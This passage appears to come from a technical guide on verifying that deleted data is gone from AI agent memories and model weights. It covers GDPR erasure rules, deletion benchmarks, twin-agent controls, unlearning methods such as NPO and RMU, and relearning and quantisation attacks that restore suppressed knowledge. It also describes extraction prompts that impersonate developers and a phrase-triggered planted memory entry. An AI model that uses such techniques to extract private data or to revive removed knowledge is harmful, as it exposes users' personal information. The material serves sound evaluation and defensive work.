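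No signature can prove that another copy doesn't exist. Linera has the same limitation. Ameur and colleagues write that an operator could show that no key to the deleted data exists anywhere, but their proof assumes that nobody kept an old master secret and can't verify it. To check that, an auditor would have to examine how the operator stores and backs up its keys.

A receipt is still useful as a record that someone carried out a specific operation on a given date. It lets a company find requests that its staff never processed, and a company that signs a false receipt creates evidence against itself. The receipt would be more informative if it listed which stores and backups the operation covered and which it didn't.

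Some certificates instead state that removing a record has no effect on the system's output. Ramesh (2026), in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, studied a memory that assigns a weight to each stored item and calculates its output from the weighted items. Removing an item with a weight of exactly zero leaves the current output unchanged. But in an example with three items, adding a new one later would have given the removed item a positive weight, so the certificate was correct only until that addition.

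### What European law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", but only in certain circumstances. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national data protection authorities, lists six grounds for a request in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). For example, the organisation may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent on which it relied. There are also five exceptions, including legal duties to keep data and the defence of legal claims. The organisation normally has a month to respond and can take two more months if it tells the person.

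The shop might therefore have to keep the payment details in case 212 while erasing an address it no longer needs. When an organisation may lawfully refuse a request, the EDPB expects it to keep protecting the data, for instance by separating them from other records or restricting their use. An agent does not need to retrieve data that the shop keeps only for its accountants.

Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as not requiring the deletion of derived data. That may be right for a general rule such as R, but it is harder to defend for a summary that repeats a customer's address, because the summary is information about an identifiable person. The EDPB also found that some organisations had only partly masked the data or replaced names with codes, and it considers neither sufficient as deletion. Properly anonymised data fall outside the law, but an organisation has to make sure that nobody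 can identify the person from them.

Chakraborttii and colleagues cite EDPB guidelines from 2019 as requiring erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" and to extend to backups, but the guidelines contain neither requirement. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) cover only requests to search engines to stop showing certain results for a person's name. Under them, the data usually stay in the search engine's index and cache, so the guidelines are a poor basis for arguing that soft deletion is illegal.

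The EDPB's 2026 report summarises an investigation by 32 authorities, to which 764 organisations responded. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited for old ones to expire. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because a backup has to stay intact to be useful after an attack or a failure. An organisation that does not change its backups should keep a list of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores.

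For the shop, this means keeping a list of deleted record numbers outside the agent's memory store, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring the address back. The list should not contain the address itself. The EDPB also recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Its recommendations are not binding, and it says only that it may issue further guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

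Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR is unsettled. The closest guidance concerns blockchains, shared databases whose past entries nobody can normally change. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a 2025 draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommended making data unidentifiable where deletion isn't technically feasible, for instance by destroying encryption keys. The EDPB adopted the final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), in July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May regards the final version as a missed opportunity to clarify when encryption makes data anonymous.

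An operator can usually delete the encrypted data from an agent's memory store as well, unlike data on a blockchain. The safest course for the shop is to destroy the key as soon as it accepts the customer's request, delete the encrypted records from the live system, and let the copies in its backups expire on a fixed schedule.

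## Testing whether the deleted experience still has effects

Destroying every copy of case 212 stops a thief from reading it, but the agent may still mishandle the next late refund. A rule or later case that nobody traced back to case 212 could lead it to skip the date check again. To find out, the shop has to run the agent and watch what it does.

### A test plan for case 212

Testing should start before the deletion. The tester copies the memory store and runs every check once while case 212 is still in it. If the agent already handles late refunds correctly at that point, correct handling after the deletion doesn't show that the deletion worked. After the deletion, the tester works through the checks below in order, starting with those that take the least work.

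| Check | What the tester does | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record absent | Looks up number 212, lists all records and repeats a search that used to return the case | Copies in raw files, and anything derived from the case |
| Derived memories | Looks up S, R and cases 305, 318 and 340, then searches the store for the same customer, amount and advice | Rewordings that the search doesn't match |
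| Fresh session | Opens a new session and asks the agent about the refund and about late refunds in general | Habits that the agent follows without stating them |
| Repeated task | Submits the request that went wrong, and similar ones, with a dummy payment system | Errors on other kinds of request |
| Paired control | Gives the same requests to a twin that never held case 212 | Differences too small for the number of requests |
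| Unrelated memories | Requests refunds that are due, and asks about orders and policies the shop meant to keep | Losses that no question touches |

The test has to run in a fresh session because an old one may still have the deleted experience in its prompt or cache. The repeated tasks should include some that closely resemble the original request, since Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat what they did in similar stored tasks. The tester should use copies of the memory store, because an agent that saves memories during a test may also save the tester's questions.

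To build the twin, the shop can restore a snapshot from the day before case 212 and replay the later requests, leaving out that case. Both agents need the same model, instructions and search settings. Without the twin as a control, a tester can't tell whether an answer came from memory, from the model's training or from a lucky guess. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) addresses a related problem in models that keep their facts in a database. It holds the model fixed and changes only the database, which separates what comes from the weights from what comes from retrieval.

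### AfterDeleteBench

AfterDeleteBench, which Saleh and colleagues published in October 2026, builds a pair of memories for each of its invented user profiles. In one, the operator has deleted a message that contained a secret code, but a summary of the message remains. In the other, a neutral message replaces the code and everything else is the same. The model receives all the remaining memory in its prompt and a question such as "What is my {attribute}?", where {attribute} is the name of the code. An answer counts only if it matches the code exactly.

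The benchmark has two test sets of 200 profiles each. One resembles the data used to develop it, and the other has new names, templates and kinds of code. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recovered the deleted code for 68% of the profiles in the first set and 64% in the second. The paired controls produced none of the codes in either set. Recovery also fell to zero when the store held only the original messages, without summaries.

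A high recovery rate was almost certain because the benchmark's "summary" is just the text of the records joined together, so the code was still in the prompt word for word. The rate therefore measures how well a small model finds and correctly reports a code in its prompt, not how often real summaries retain secrets. The comparison with the controls is more informative because it shows that the codes came from the deleted message and not from guessing.

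The results also varied with how the records held the code.

| How the records held the code | Recovered, first set (of 50) | Recovered, second set (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated once | 48 | 44 |
| Restated in several records | 38 | 36 |
| Stated with related clues | 50 | 48 |
| Split across several records | 0 | 0 |

Saleh and colleagues also tested whether models could recover a secret when only pieces of it remained. They used two sets of 104 new profiles, with codes made of a region, a memorable word and a number. They stored each part in a separate, labelled record and told the model how to join them. The complete code was nowhere in the memory the model read. The table gives the percentage of codes each model recovered in the two sets.

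| Model | Complete code survives | Only the parts survive | After removing the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 / 59 | 82 / 62 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 72 | 99 / 86 | 0 / 0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 96 / 97 | 92 / 92 | 0 / 0 |

A search of the store for the complete code would have found nothing, yet the models could still produce 62% to 99% of the codes. In another version, the researchers left out the number. No model could then give a complete code, but the region and the word each appeared in 69 to 104 of the 104 replies, depending on the model and test set. A tester who scored only complete codes would have recorded a perfect result even though the agent revealed two of the three parts.

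Removing the closure reduced recovery to zero in every setting where the researchers tried it. Because the benchmark has complete provenance records, this result mainly confirms that the model had no other access to the codes.

### Disclosures that the scoring missed

When Saleh and colleagues first ran the benchmark on Mistral and Phi-3, both models scored zero. The instructions required the answer in a nested field, but the scoring program read only a top-level field. Qwen often used the top-level field anyway, so its scores had not revealed the mismatch.

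The researchers had not kept the raw replies from that run, so they repeated the test on new profiles and saved the replies. Under the old instructions, Mistral's replies contained the code for 148 of 200 profiles in one set and 131 in the other, and Phi-3's replies contained it for 150 and 146. The official score for both models was still zero. After the researchers corrected the instructions, the program counted 141 and 112 recoveries for Mistral, and 150 and 144 for Phi-3.

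An agent could therefore reveal three quarters of its secrets and pass the test. Keeping the raw replies and searching them for the secret guards against this. The run before deletion also helps, because a score of zero while the secret is still in memory shows that the test is broken. The shop could make a similar mistake by counting only calls to its refund tool. If the agent began to issue store credit instead, the count of improper refunds would fall to zero.

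The choice of questions also matters. In AfterDeleteBench, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question, so asking more rarely helped, but nobody had told those models to withhold anything. When Yao and colleagues asked agents what they had been told to forget, the agents revealed the information in response to that one question in 87% to 100% of sessions.

### What a write filter can and can't do

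An agent that reveals a deleted code may also save its own answer as a new memory. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter meant to prevent this. When the operator deletes a code, the software stores a keyed fingerprint of it, so the filter can recognise the code without a readable copy. The filter then rejects any new memory that matches the fingerprint.

In these runs, the tester could ask a fixed series of questions. The filter let no code back into memory, but Qwen still revealed 73.5% of the codes in one test set and 74.5% in the other. In a fresh session without the earlier conversation, it revealed 68% and 63.5%. It was reading the old summary, which was in the store before the filter had anything to check.

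To measure the effect of a new copy, the researchers compared agents that could save the code with agents that couldn't. Of 76 codes that Qwen had revealed in the first set, it repeated 64 in a fresh session without the new copy and all 76 with it. In the second set, the new copy raised the number from 58 to 69 of 75. Mistral's numbers changed little, and Phi-3's fell slightly. A filter is therefore most useful once the closure is gone, when a new copy is the main way for the secret to return.

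The filter matches only exact copies, so it would miss a copy with different capitalisation or spacing. It would have nothing to match in case 212, because the harmful part is a missing date check. Filtering for that would require judging whether a new record shows the agent paying refunds carelessly, which brings back the difficulties of an unreliable evaluator.

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how an agent that keeps saving a wrong answer to memory can make it look well supported, because one source becomes several that seem independent. In four memory designs, the effect lasted through a correction and 30 further queries that didn't reinforce it. It did not appear when the agent could only read its memory. A single test with saving switched off would miss this, so the shop should also let a copy of the agent work normally for a while and then repeat the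 fresh-session and refund tests. Such follow-ups seem uncommon. Xu and colleagues note that one audit of leftover memory in their survey did not test for later recurrence. The failures that returned after rollback show why such a test is needed.

### Canaries and the baseline before deletion

AfterDeleteBench doesn't test an agent that keeps the original message, so its 68% doesn't show how much difference the deletion made. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include that comparison in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They use "deployment-time memorization" to mean the recoverable information about users that builds up in an agent's external memory, as opposed to what the model memorised in training.

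The researchers planted canaries (invented, unmistakable facts) in chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each canary was a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There are about 5.6 billion possible tokens, so an agent could not realistically guess the right one. They then asked for the token directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or pretended to be developers who needed a copy of its memory.

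Even without any deletion, storing summaries of key facts instead of raw messages reduced the share of canaries the attacks extracted from 73% to 29% for an agent running on Gemma 3 12B, and from 70% to 28% for one on GPT-4o-mini. The agents' ability to answer questions about the user fell by only about five percentage points.

The researchers tested deletion on 50 histories. The table shows the share of canaries that the attacks could still extract from the agent running on Gemma.

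| What the operator deletes | Raw messages in the store | Key-fact summaries in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The canary in the original messages | 0% | 21% |
| The canary in the originals and the summaries | 0% | 0% |

With summaries in the store, deleting the canary from the original messages had no effect. The summaries had left out most of the canaries from the start, so a tester who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that the deletion had removed 79% of them. On GPT-4o-mini, 22% survived the same deletion. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned messages, deleting the affected summaries, and replacing the canary with a redaction mark each brought the figure to zero.

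Canaries suit a live system because an operator can plant one, request its deletion and test the result without risking anybody's data. But a program that searches for an exact token can't detect a paraphrase, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real deletion requests usually concern facts an agent can reword.

### Memories that the agent fails to find

An agent may fail a question because its search missed a record that is still in the store. In the experiments on inferred secrets described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested each model both through the system's own search and with the surviving evidence in its prompt. From the two recovery rates they calculate a *hidden-risk share*:

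(recovery from the surviving evidence − recovery through the search) / recovery from the surviving evidence.

In the simplest of their memory designs, this share was 5% to 9% before any deletion. It rose to between 39% and 42% after they deleted the messages that stated the secret, and to between 76% and 82% after they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model. In the most extreme configuration, the assistant answered 4.2% of the questions through its own search but could answer 54.2% from the surviving records.

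The clean-up helps create this gap because it uses a search to find what to delete. The records that survive tend to be the ones that are hard to find by searching, so the agent looks clean until somebody rewords a question or changes the search settings. The shop can repeat the double test by putting every remaining record about refunds directly into the prompt, a few at a time, and checking whether the agent makes the old mistake.

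### Testing a way of acting

In most of these experiments, researchers plant a secret and look for it in the agent's replies. Case 212 was harmful because it showed the agent a way of acting, and an agent can keep acting that way without mentioning the case. Ameur and colleagues cite behavioural analyses in which deleted memories kept influencing later answers, but few tests yet measure such influence on an agent's actions.

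Searching the agent's stored text for signs of the harmful experience may not reveal its remaining effects. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes "memory laundering", in which an agent summarises a hostile exchange and the summary keeps the hostile framing, but standard toxicity detectors don't flag it. The summary still influences what the agent writes later.

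Yao and colleagues came closest to testing the agent's behavior in their experiment with the withdrawn request to avoid a service provider. In each of 30 episodes, the agent had to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one, with the two listed in both orders. Whether the researchers deleted the memory record or told the agent to forget the request, the agent still avoided the provider every time. It never stated the reason, so a search for the forgotten text would have found nothing and given the deletion a perfect score.

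The twin avoided the provider 32% of the time, while the agent that kept its summaries avoided it 80% of the time, a leftover effect of 48 percentage points. Without a twin, a tester might have assumed that an unbiased agent would avoid the provider half the time, and so calculated an effect of only 30 points.

Yao and colleagues also ran their probing questions on the twins and discarded any that produced false alarms. They had considered using a language model to judge whether a reply leaked the information, but it flagged 34% of the replies from agents that had never received the information. Anyone who uses such a judge to grade conduct should also test it on twins.

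To test the behavior of the shop's agent, a tester would send it a fixed set of scripted requests. Some would ask for late refunds, with different products, amounts and tones, and others would ask for refunds that are due. A few could ask for discounts or free shipping, to check whether the agent had extended the habit to those requests. The tester would record each decision and the steps that led to it. The table shows invented results for three measures.

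| Measure | Before deletion | After deletion | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund that isn't due | 90% | 14% | 10% |
| Decides without checking the purchase date | 95% | 40% | 12% |
| Refuses a refund that is due | 2% | 9% | 3% |

The leftover share of an effect is (after − twin) / (before − twin). It is 4/80, or 5%, for improper payments and 28/83, or 34%, for skipped date checks. The deletion seems to have worked if only the payments are measured, but recording the agent's steps as well shows that it still skips date checks more often than the twin. The agent may be reaching the right decision only because many customers mention when they bought the product, and it could fail again with customers who don't.

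The last row shows a different problem. The agent now refuses more customers who are entitled to a refund, perhaps because the clean-up removed good cases along with the bad ones.

### Checking what should remain

An agent with an empty memory would pass every test for traces of case 212. AfterDeleteBench, like BEMULA, therefore also uses 100 questions and tasks to check what should remain. The agent got all 100 right after ordinary deletion, after removal of the closure, and with the write filter on.

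However, all the facts in that check had support outside the deleted record, so it could reveal only severe damage. Memories that draw on both the deleted record and sound ones, such as the summary S, are harder cases. The shop should choose some of its questions from the topics of the other 19 cases behind S, because the agent is most likely to have lost those lessons. It should also ask these questions before the deletion, because a question the agent could never answer correctly can't reveal a loss.

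### How many trials are enough

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. If the agent fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
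|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the shop receives 10,000 late refund requests a year, a clean result in 200 trials is compatible with as many as 150 improper refunds. The shop would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower that bound to ten. Chen and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0% to 0% for their successful deletions, but they tested only 50 histories. If each history counts as one trial, the true rate could be nearly 6%.

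The bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. In AfterDeleteBench, asking one direct question recovered only 68% of the codes in the first set while the summaries were still in place. If no codes turn up in 200 later trials, the bound on how many remain recoverable is therefore about 1.5% / 0.68, or 2.2%. The question recovered none of the codes split across several records, even with the summaries in place, so recovering none of them after removing the closure is not evidence that the removal worked.

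Repeating a question doesn't always add an independent trial. Saleh and colleagues set their models to always choose the most likely word, so a repeated prompt should get the same reply. Their benchmark also reuses 200 profiles in many configurations, and they warn against counting each reuse as a separate profile. Suppose a tester asks ten questions about each of 20 secrets, and the results for each secret have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 answers are then equivalent to about 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 36, independent answers, and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 8%.

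What counts as a trial depends on the claim being tested. A company that sells memory software wants to know how often its delete function fails, so it needs to test many different deleted records. The shop has deleted one case and wants to know how often the agent will now pay an improper refund, so it needs to test many different refund requests. A clean result for case 212 is only weak evidence about the next case the shop deletes.

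The cleaned agent's error rate should usually be compared with the twin's rather than with zero, because the twin makes mistakes too. In the invented results above, the cleaned agent paid 14% of the refunds that weren't due and the twin paid 10%. With 200 such requests to each agent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the agents are equivalent. Yao and colleagues give the same warning about their own comparison, which found no detectable difference between the repaired agents and the twins.

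To claim equivalence, the shop has to decide in advance the largest difference in failure rates it can accept, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If it chooses five percentage points and uses a 90% interval (the usual choice for such tests), and both agents' true failure rate is 10%, it would need to test each agent on about 620 requests to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Giving both agents the same requests can reduce that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

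Even a large set of test requests can miss an entry's effects if none of the requests trigger them. If an attacker planted an entry that takes effect only when a customer uses a certain phrase, 3,000 ordinary requests might never contain that phrase. The tester should therefore write some of the requests from the entry's text, which is another reason to keep the entry in quarantine until the tests are ready.

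## How verification differs for trained weights

A tester can begin checking a deletion from the memory store by looking up record 212. If the shop had instead fine-tuned its model on the 1,000 cases (trained the existing model further on this smaller set of examples), the bad refund would affect the agent through the model's weights, and the tester would have no record to look up.

### Why a training example has no address

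Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and measures the model's loss, a number that rises as the model finds the correct text less probable. It then moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. For a batch of *b* examples, the weights *w* change as follows:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇L(w(t), xᵢ), summed over the examples xᵢ in the batch.

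Here η sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇L describes how the loss on one example changes with each weight.

With batches of 32 and six passes through the 1,000 cases, training takes just under 190 steps, six of which use case 212. In each of those six, the software averages the case's gradient with those of 31 other cases and uses the result to update weights that all the cases share. Every later step starts from weights that case 212 has altered, so the case also affects what the model learns from the others.

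*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) discusses a method that logs the change each training example makes to the weights and later subtracts it. Later training steps started from the altered weights, so the subtraction doesn't correct them.

Some models do store their examples separately. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item by finding the most similar stored examples, and *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) calls deletion from it trivial. An agent's store of raw cases is similar, as long as the agent has not yet written anything based on them.

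### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning must produce each possible set of weights with the same probability as training without the deleted data would. Xu and colleagues stress that matching the answers of a model trained without that data on a finite list of prompts is not enough. The direct way to meet the definition is to discard the model and train again on the remaining data. For a large language model, this usually takes too much computation to repeat for every deletion request.

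Repeating a small fine-tuning run is much more practical. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 records in 186 steps. To remove 200 of the records, they went back to the original model and trained it on the other 800, which took 150 steps. The shop could remove case 212 in the same way. This would not remove anything the original model learned before the shop fine-tuned it.

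Sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated (SISA) training reduces the work of deletion by planning for it before training starts. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced the method in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the model before each addition.

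For example, the shop could divide its 1,000 cases into five shards of 200, each with five slices of 40. If case 212 is in the fourth slice of its shard, the software reloads the model it saved before adding that slice and retrains from there without the case. The other four models weren't trained on case 212, so they don't change.

Smaller shards take less time to retrain, but each model learns from less data. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compared 5 shards with 200 on Covertype, a dataset about forest types. Retraining one shard took 3.4 seconds with 5 shards and 0.026 seconds with 200, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. Sharding also saves much less time when deletion requests arrive together, because ten randomly chosen deletions from five equal shards would affect about 4.5 of the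 shards on average.

SISA has rarely been used in large language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as rarely practical because it needs a special training process and far more storage. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that developers can't apply it to a model they have already trained.

The method also depends on keeping the shards isolated. *IDSISA* (2026) improves accuracy by letting the models for different shards learn from one another, but after a deletion the developer has to retrain every model that the deleted data could have reached through the others. Derived memories cause the same closure problem in an agent's store.

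### Certified removal

Certified removal allows a faster procedure, provided that its result differs from retraining by no more than a proven amount. Guo and colleagues write A(D) for the model that a partly random training algorithm A produces from the dataset D. The removal procedure M is ε-certified if, for every dataset D, every example *x* in it and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D \ x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε,

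where D \ x is the dataset without *x*. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.105. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model learned from *x* and then had it removed, or that it never saw *x*. Examining the weights could raise the observer's estimate of the first possibility from 50% to 52.5% at most. A looser version of the definition also adds a small allowance δ to each probability bound.

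Guo and colleagues achieve this for linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take a single corrective step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient, and H is a matrix describing how the loss on the remaining data curves around w*. For least-squares regression, the step produces exactly the weights that retraining would. For logistic regression, it leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted example, so the original training has to include enough random noise to hide that error. The bound on the error grows with every removal, so the operator eventually has to retrain.

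Weights that are close to those from retraining without a deleted example can still reveal that the example was in the training data. In an illustration by Guo and colleagues, each training example controls its own weight, which would be exactly zero if the example had never been in the data. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 leaves evidence that the example was there.

The proof requires a simple loss function. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a matrix of 10¹⁸ entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the calculation intractable for large language models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) relaxes the definition so that the guarantee must hold only for most datasets, but no such certificate is available for the kind of model that runs the shop's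 agent.

### Approximate unlearning with NPO and RMU

Developers of language models therefore mostly use approximate unlearning, which trains the existing model further to suppress the unwanted data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the *forget set*, the examples to be forgotten. Its updates stay just as strong after the model has stopped producing those examples, and the model soon writes gibberish.

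Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push weaker as the model forgets. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives an unwanted response, divided by the probability under the original model. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

over the forget set, where β is a positive setting. Differentiating this shows that NPO multiplies each example's gradient-ascent step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the response has become a tenth as likely, and 0.02 when it has become a hundredth as likely. Developers usually combine NPO with ordinary training on a *retain set*, the data the model should keep.

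Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the biographies. For case 212, NPO would make the model less likely to pay that refund in response to that message. It wouldn't teach the model to check the purchase date, and the model might make a different mistake.

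RMU changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method pushes the activations on forgotten material towards a fixed random vector *u* while keeping those on retained material near their original values. The loss has the form

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where *h* and *h*₀ are the activations of the new and original models, x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets, and *c* and α are settings. With its activations pushed off course, the model can no longer answer properly on the forgotten topic.

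*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of RMU called CUT, which steers activations towards those of a "novice". On questions about hazardous biology, CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost much of its harmless knowledge of virology. RMU is designed to remove a whole topic, so using it against case 212 could damage the agent's handling of every refund.

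### What tests of the finished model can show

In a behavioural test, evaluators ask the model about the data it was meant to forget. A wrong answer may mean that the information is gone, that the model still contains it but doesn't output it, or that unlearning has damaged the model in general. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) notes that tests based on the model's outputs don't measure whether the knowledge is still accessible inside it.

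A membership test instead looks for signs that a particular record was in the training data. A model usually has a lower loss on text it has trained on, so the tester compares the loss on the records it was meant to forget with the loss on records it has never seen. The result is often an AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the test separates the two groups. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and many researchers take that as evidence of forgetting.

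Gulati and Wunder checked this assumption on models they had retrained without the forgotten records, for which a valid test should score about 0.5. On a set of scientific abstracts, the scores were 0.474 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.473 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a set of book passages, they were 0.122 and 0.257, so the test would have wrongly indicated that the records had not been deleted.

The likely cause was that the comparison records came from a different pool of books than the forgotten passages. When the researchers switched to unused passages from the same pool, the Qwen score moved from 0.257 to 0.523. The shop could make the same error by comparing deleted refund cases with questions about delivery. Even after retraining, the model would be more familiar with the refund cases because it had trained on other refunds.

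A badly damaged model can also score near 0.5, so Gulati and Wunder added further conditions. The loss on the forgotten records had to move at least half as far as retraining would move it, and the loss on retained records could move no more than a fifth of that distance. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could rise by at most 10%.

Retraining met all the conditions in all three runs on the abstracts with Llama-3.2-1B. No tested setting of NPO, gradient ascent or SCRUB met them all, even though all three methods included training on retained data. At four of seven strengths, gradient ascent gave an average membership score near chance but raised perplexity on the retained records at least 12-fold. Both models were small, and other settings might do better.

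Ordinary maintenance can also look like partial forgetting. When the researchers trained a model on 200 new abstracts without deleting anything, its loss on the forget set changed 13% as much as it did after retraining. An auditor needs to measure this drift before deciding how much change counts as evidence of deletion.

An auditor who has the model from before and after retraining can compare each record's loss in the two versions. This comparison identified the deleted records with an AUC above 0.99. But if only one record in 101 had been deleted, Gulati and Wunder estimate that between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would actually have been deleted. An insider could use the same comparison to learn whose data a company had removed.

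Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) ask in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* whether the company can show the user any evidence of deletion. They measured how well the change between the original and unlearned models separates the user's data from everyone else's. They tested eleven unlearning methods on Llama 3 models, and none did well on this measure while also forgetting the data, keeping other abilities and hiding which data had been deleted. NPO damaged abilities the model should have kept, as did RMU, which also left signs of what it had removed.

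Tiwary and colleagues then improved the scores with a filter. The original model drafts each answer, and the software rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. With this filter, all eleven methods matched a retrained model on evidence of deletion and on hiding what was deleted. But the user's data are still in the weights of the original model, which the company continues to run. This is closer to hiding a record from an agent's memory retrieval than to removing it. The user also has to trust the company's measurement, because only the company holds both models.

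### Bringing forgotten knowledge back

If unlearning has only suppressed some information, a little more training may restore it. Researchers call such training a relearning attack. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) trained unlearned models for 100 steps on examples from the forget set, the data they were meant to forget. The score for word-for-word recall rose from 0.4 to 91.0 for models unlearned with RMU and from 0 to 18.5 for those unlearned with NPO. Because the extra training used forgotten data, these figures alone don't show whether the models recovered it or learned it afresh.

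One way to separate them is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%, splitting the set so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. In a model unlearned with RMU, this training raised accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions from 28.7% to 54.6%. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 33.0% to 64.3% with RMU alone, but only from 31.7% to 33.7% when two defences were added.

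The other control is a model that never saw the data, like the twin in tests of agent memory. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) gave this control and the unlearned models the same additional training on a tenth of the forget set. Text from the forget set stayed hard to extract from the control throughout. It stayed nearly as hard to extract from a model unlearned with one version of NPO, so relearning doesn't defeat every method equally.

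The result of a relearning test depends on how aggressively the tester retrains the model. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a low learning rate recovered almost nothing, but with a higher rate and ten passes through the data, the extraction score reached 0.999 out of 1 for RMU and 0.820 for NPO. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to a Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with RMU. Some models in that paper seemed to resist relearning, but they had already lost their general abilities, which may explain why little was recovered.

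Deleted information can return without a deliberate attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that ordinary instruction tuning of Llama-3.2-3B brought back some forgotten knowledge, although the new training examples didn't contain it. A company that regularly updates its model would have to repeat its deletion tests after each update.

Compressing the model can have a similar effect. Companies often use quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. A simple 4-bit scheme rounds every weight in the group to a multiple of 0.1. If unlearning changed one weight from 0.34 to 0.31, both values round to 0.3, and the change disappears. An 8-bit scheme rounds to multiples of 0.00625, so the two values stay different.

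In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning methods designed to protect a model's other abilities left 21% of the target knowledge on average, and that 83% was present after 4-bit compression. These methods protect the rest of the model by changing the weights only slightly, and compression can easily round such small changes away.

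More recent results suggest that the risk depends on the set-up. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested Llama-3-8B with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. After unlearning with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, the model scored 0.008 on the forgotten facts. Simulated 4-bit compression of the adapter raised the score to 0.151, but this increase disappeared when they merged the adapter into the model before compressing it.

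Khan and Sohel's 8-bit compression results suggest a fault in the test. Every method scored zero on the forgotten facts after compression, even NPO and RMU, which had scored 0.636 and 0.580 before it and so had barely forgotten anything. Khan and Sohel also call 8-bit compression harmless because of these zeros. Their own method passed the 4-bit test in every run, but its accuracy on retained facts was below 5%.

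*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that compression alone recovered little of the unlearned information, while changing how the software chose the model's output words recovered much more. A tester who tried only compression would have underestimated how much information remained.

### What the final weights cannot prove

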